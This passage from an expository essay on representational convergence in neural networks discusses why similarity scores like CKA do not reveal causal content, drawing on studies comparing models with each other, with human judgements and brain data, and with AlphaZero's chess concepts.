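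These small probabilities reflect how a network arranges its categories. In the first network, trucks lie close to ships, and in the second they lie close to horses. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of networks that arrange groups of inputs in different orders, like the birds and vehicles in the earlier example. As they increase the size of the output weights, both networks become more confident in the same labels. In one series, the KL divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001. The representations do not change, and their mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 if they were linearly equivalent, never exceeds 0.001.

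Something similar happened in networks trained to classify small photographs. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network's representations, and between cars and horses in another's. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This shows that networks with nearly equal scores can have different representations. It is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to place every category near all those it resembles.

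Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between networks, which counts differences in log probability even for very improbable labels. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε on a scale where 1 means no similarity. For a network with 4,096 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001, so it has little practical use for large models. But in small experiments, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. This supports the idea that larger networks converge, even though accuracy alone does not guarantee it.

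### Why similarity scores do not measure causal content

None of these scores measures what a network represents about causes. Suppose two networks receive a barometer reading, and each stores the probability of low air pressure and the probability of a storm. One has learned the correct barometer model and the other has learned the rival model. The networks store the same two numbers for every reading, so CKA and neighbour overlap are both 1, but their models predict different outcomes if someone forces the mercury down.

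A low score is equally uninformative about causes. The network with the stretched coordinate answers every question the same way as the original, including questions about interventions, so the two cannot have incompatible causal models.

Researchers could compare how two networks represent descriptions of interventions, but comparing the networks' predictions is a more direct way to find out whether they disagree about causes. The networks might represent "someone has forced the mercury down" in the same way and still draw different conclusions from it in later layers.

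Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a more general objection, based on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. Correlations between states and inputs can't show which interpretation is correct, even when they match across two networks. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, which requires experiments on internal mechanisms like those that interpretability researchers carry out.

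Some evidence of convergence comes from networks that predict the effects of actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on simulated tasks such as moving through a maze and pushing an object. Each predictor received images through a different fixed vision network. At the start of training, the predictors were usually less alike than their vision networks. Those with transformer-based vision networks generally became more alike during training, so their similarity did not come only from the vision networks. The predictor with an older, convolutional vision network did not converge with the others.

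The researchers also joined the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another, with a small trained adapter in between. Several of these combinations could still plan successfully. This is better evidence of shared content than a similarity score, because the later layers have to use the early layers' output. However, the result covers only the actions and environments tested, and the adapter may account for some of the success.

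### Comparing models with people

Even if models converge with one another, they might converge on concepts that people don't have. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early direct comparison, examined how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represent 4,442 words. The models closely matched people on aspects of meaning such as emotion, but less closely on how things look, feel or sound and on the movements people associate with them. GPT-4 matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. Both models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the gap.

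*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) studied how language models represent concepts they have to infer from context. The representations converged on a structure that stayed much the same across contexts. This structure predicted people's judgements and matched patterns of activity in the human brain, although the models had learned only from text.

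Such results show that models and people can group things in similar ways, but they do not test whether the two agree about causes. Someone can judge a barometer to be more like a thermometer than like an umbrella without having any opinion about whether barometers cause storms.

Comparisons with the brain have the same limitation, and network size complicates them too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. In 22 of them, researchers fitted a linear model to predict brain activity from a network's activity and measured its accuracy. Several studies found that larger networks predict brain activity better, but a larger network also gives the linear model more inputs. When one group compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of larger networks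 shrank or reversed.

Another study in the review found that networks trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, predicted brain activity almost as well as networks trained on billions. Further improvements in predicting text did not increase the match. The evidence as a whole fits partial overlap between brains and models better than steady convergence as models improve, although López-Cardona and colleagues interpret it as support for the Platonic hypothesis.

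### Learning chess concepts from AlphaZero

Even if people lack a concept that a model uses, they may be able to learn it. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity and finding chess positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people lack but can grasp.

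The study had a small sample of four players and could include only concepts that the researchers managed to extract, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be extracted and taught this way. It does show that a difference in concepts need not be permanent, because people can sometimes learn the model's concepts.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to separate concepts from causal models. The rules determine what each move does to the board, so AlphaZero and a grandmaster have the same model of those effects. They differ in which features of a position they treat as important and which plans they consider. In domains where the rules are not known in advance, an unfamiliar concept might reflect a different causal model, or only a different way of summarising the same causes.

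### Human causal models as a standard

People's causal models are incomplete. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of a vase that breaks because a cat knocks it off a shelf. This explanation leaves out how stress spreads through the material and cracks it, but it is enough to decide where to put the next vase. Most human causal models are useful approximations of this kind. People also sometimes see causes where there are none, because a wrong causal model can seem more workable than no model.

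Lange and Kording argue that a causal model depends on the goals and abilities of whoever uses it. People pay attention to causes they can act on and to events on a human scale. An AI system with different sensors and possible actions might do well with different variables. Its causal model could then differ from ours without either being wrong, provided both predict the same effects for the interventions they can both describe.

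Where networks and humans disagree, the human model is not always better. A network that represented LDL and HDL separately would match the human concept of total cholesterol less closely but could better predict the effects of some drugs.
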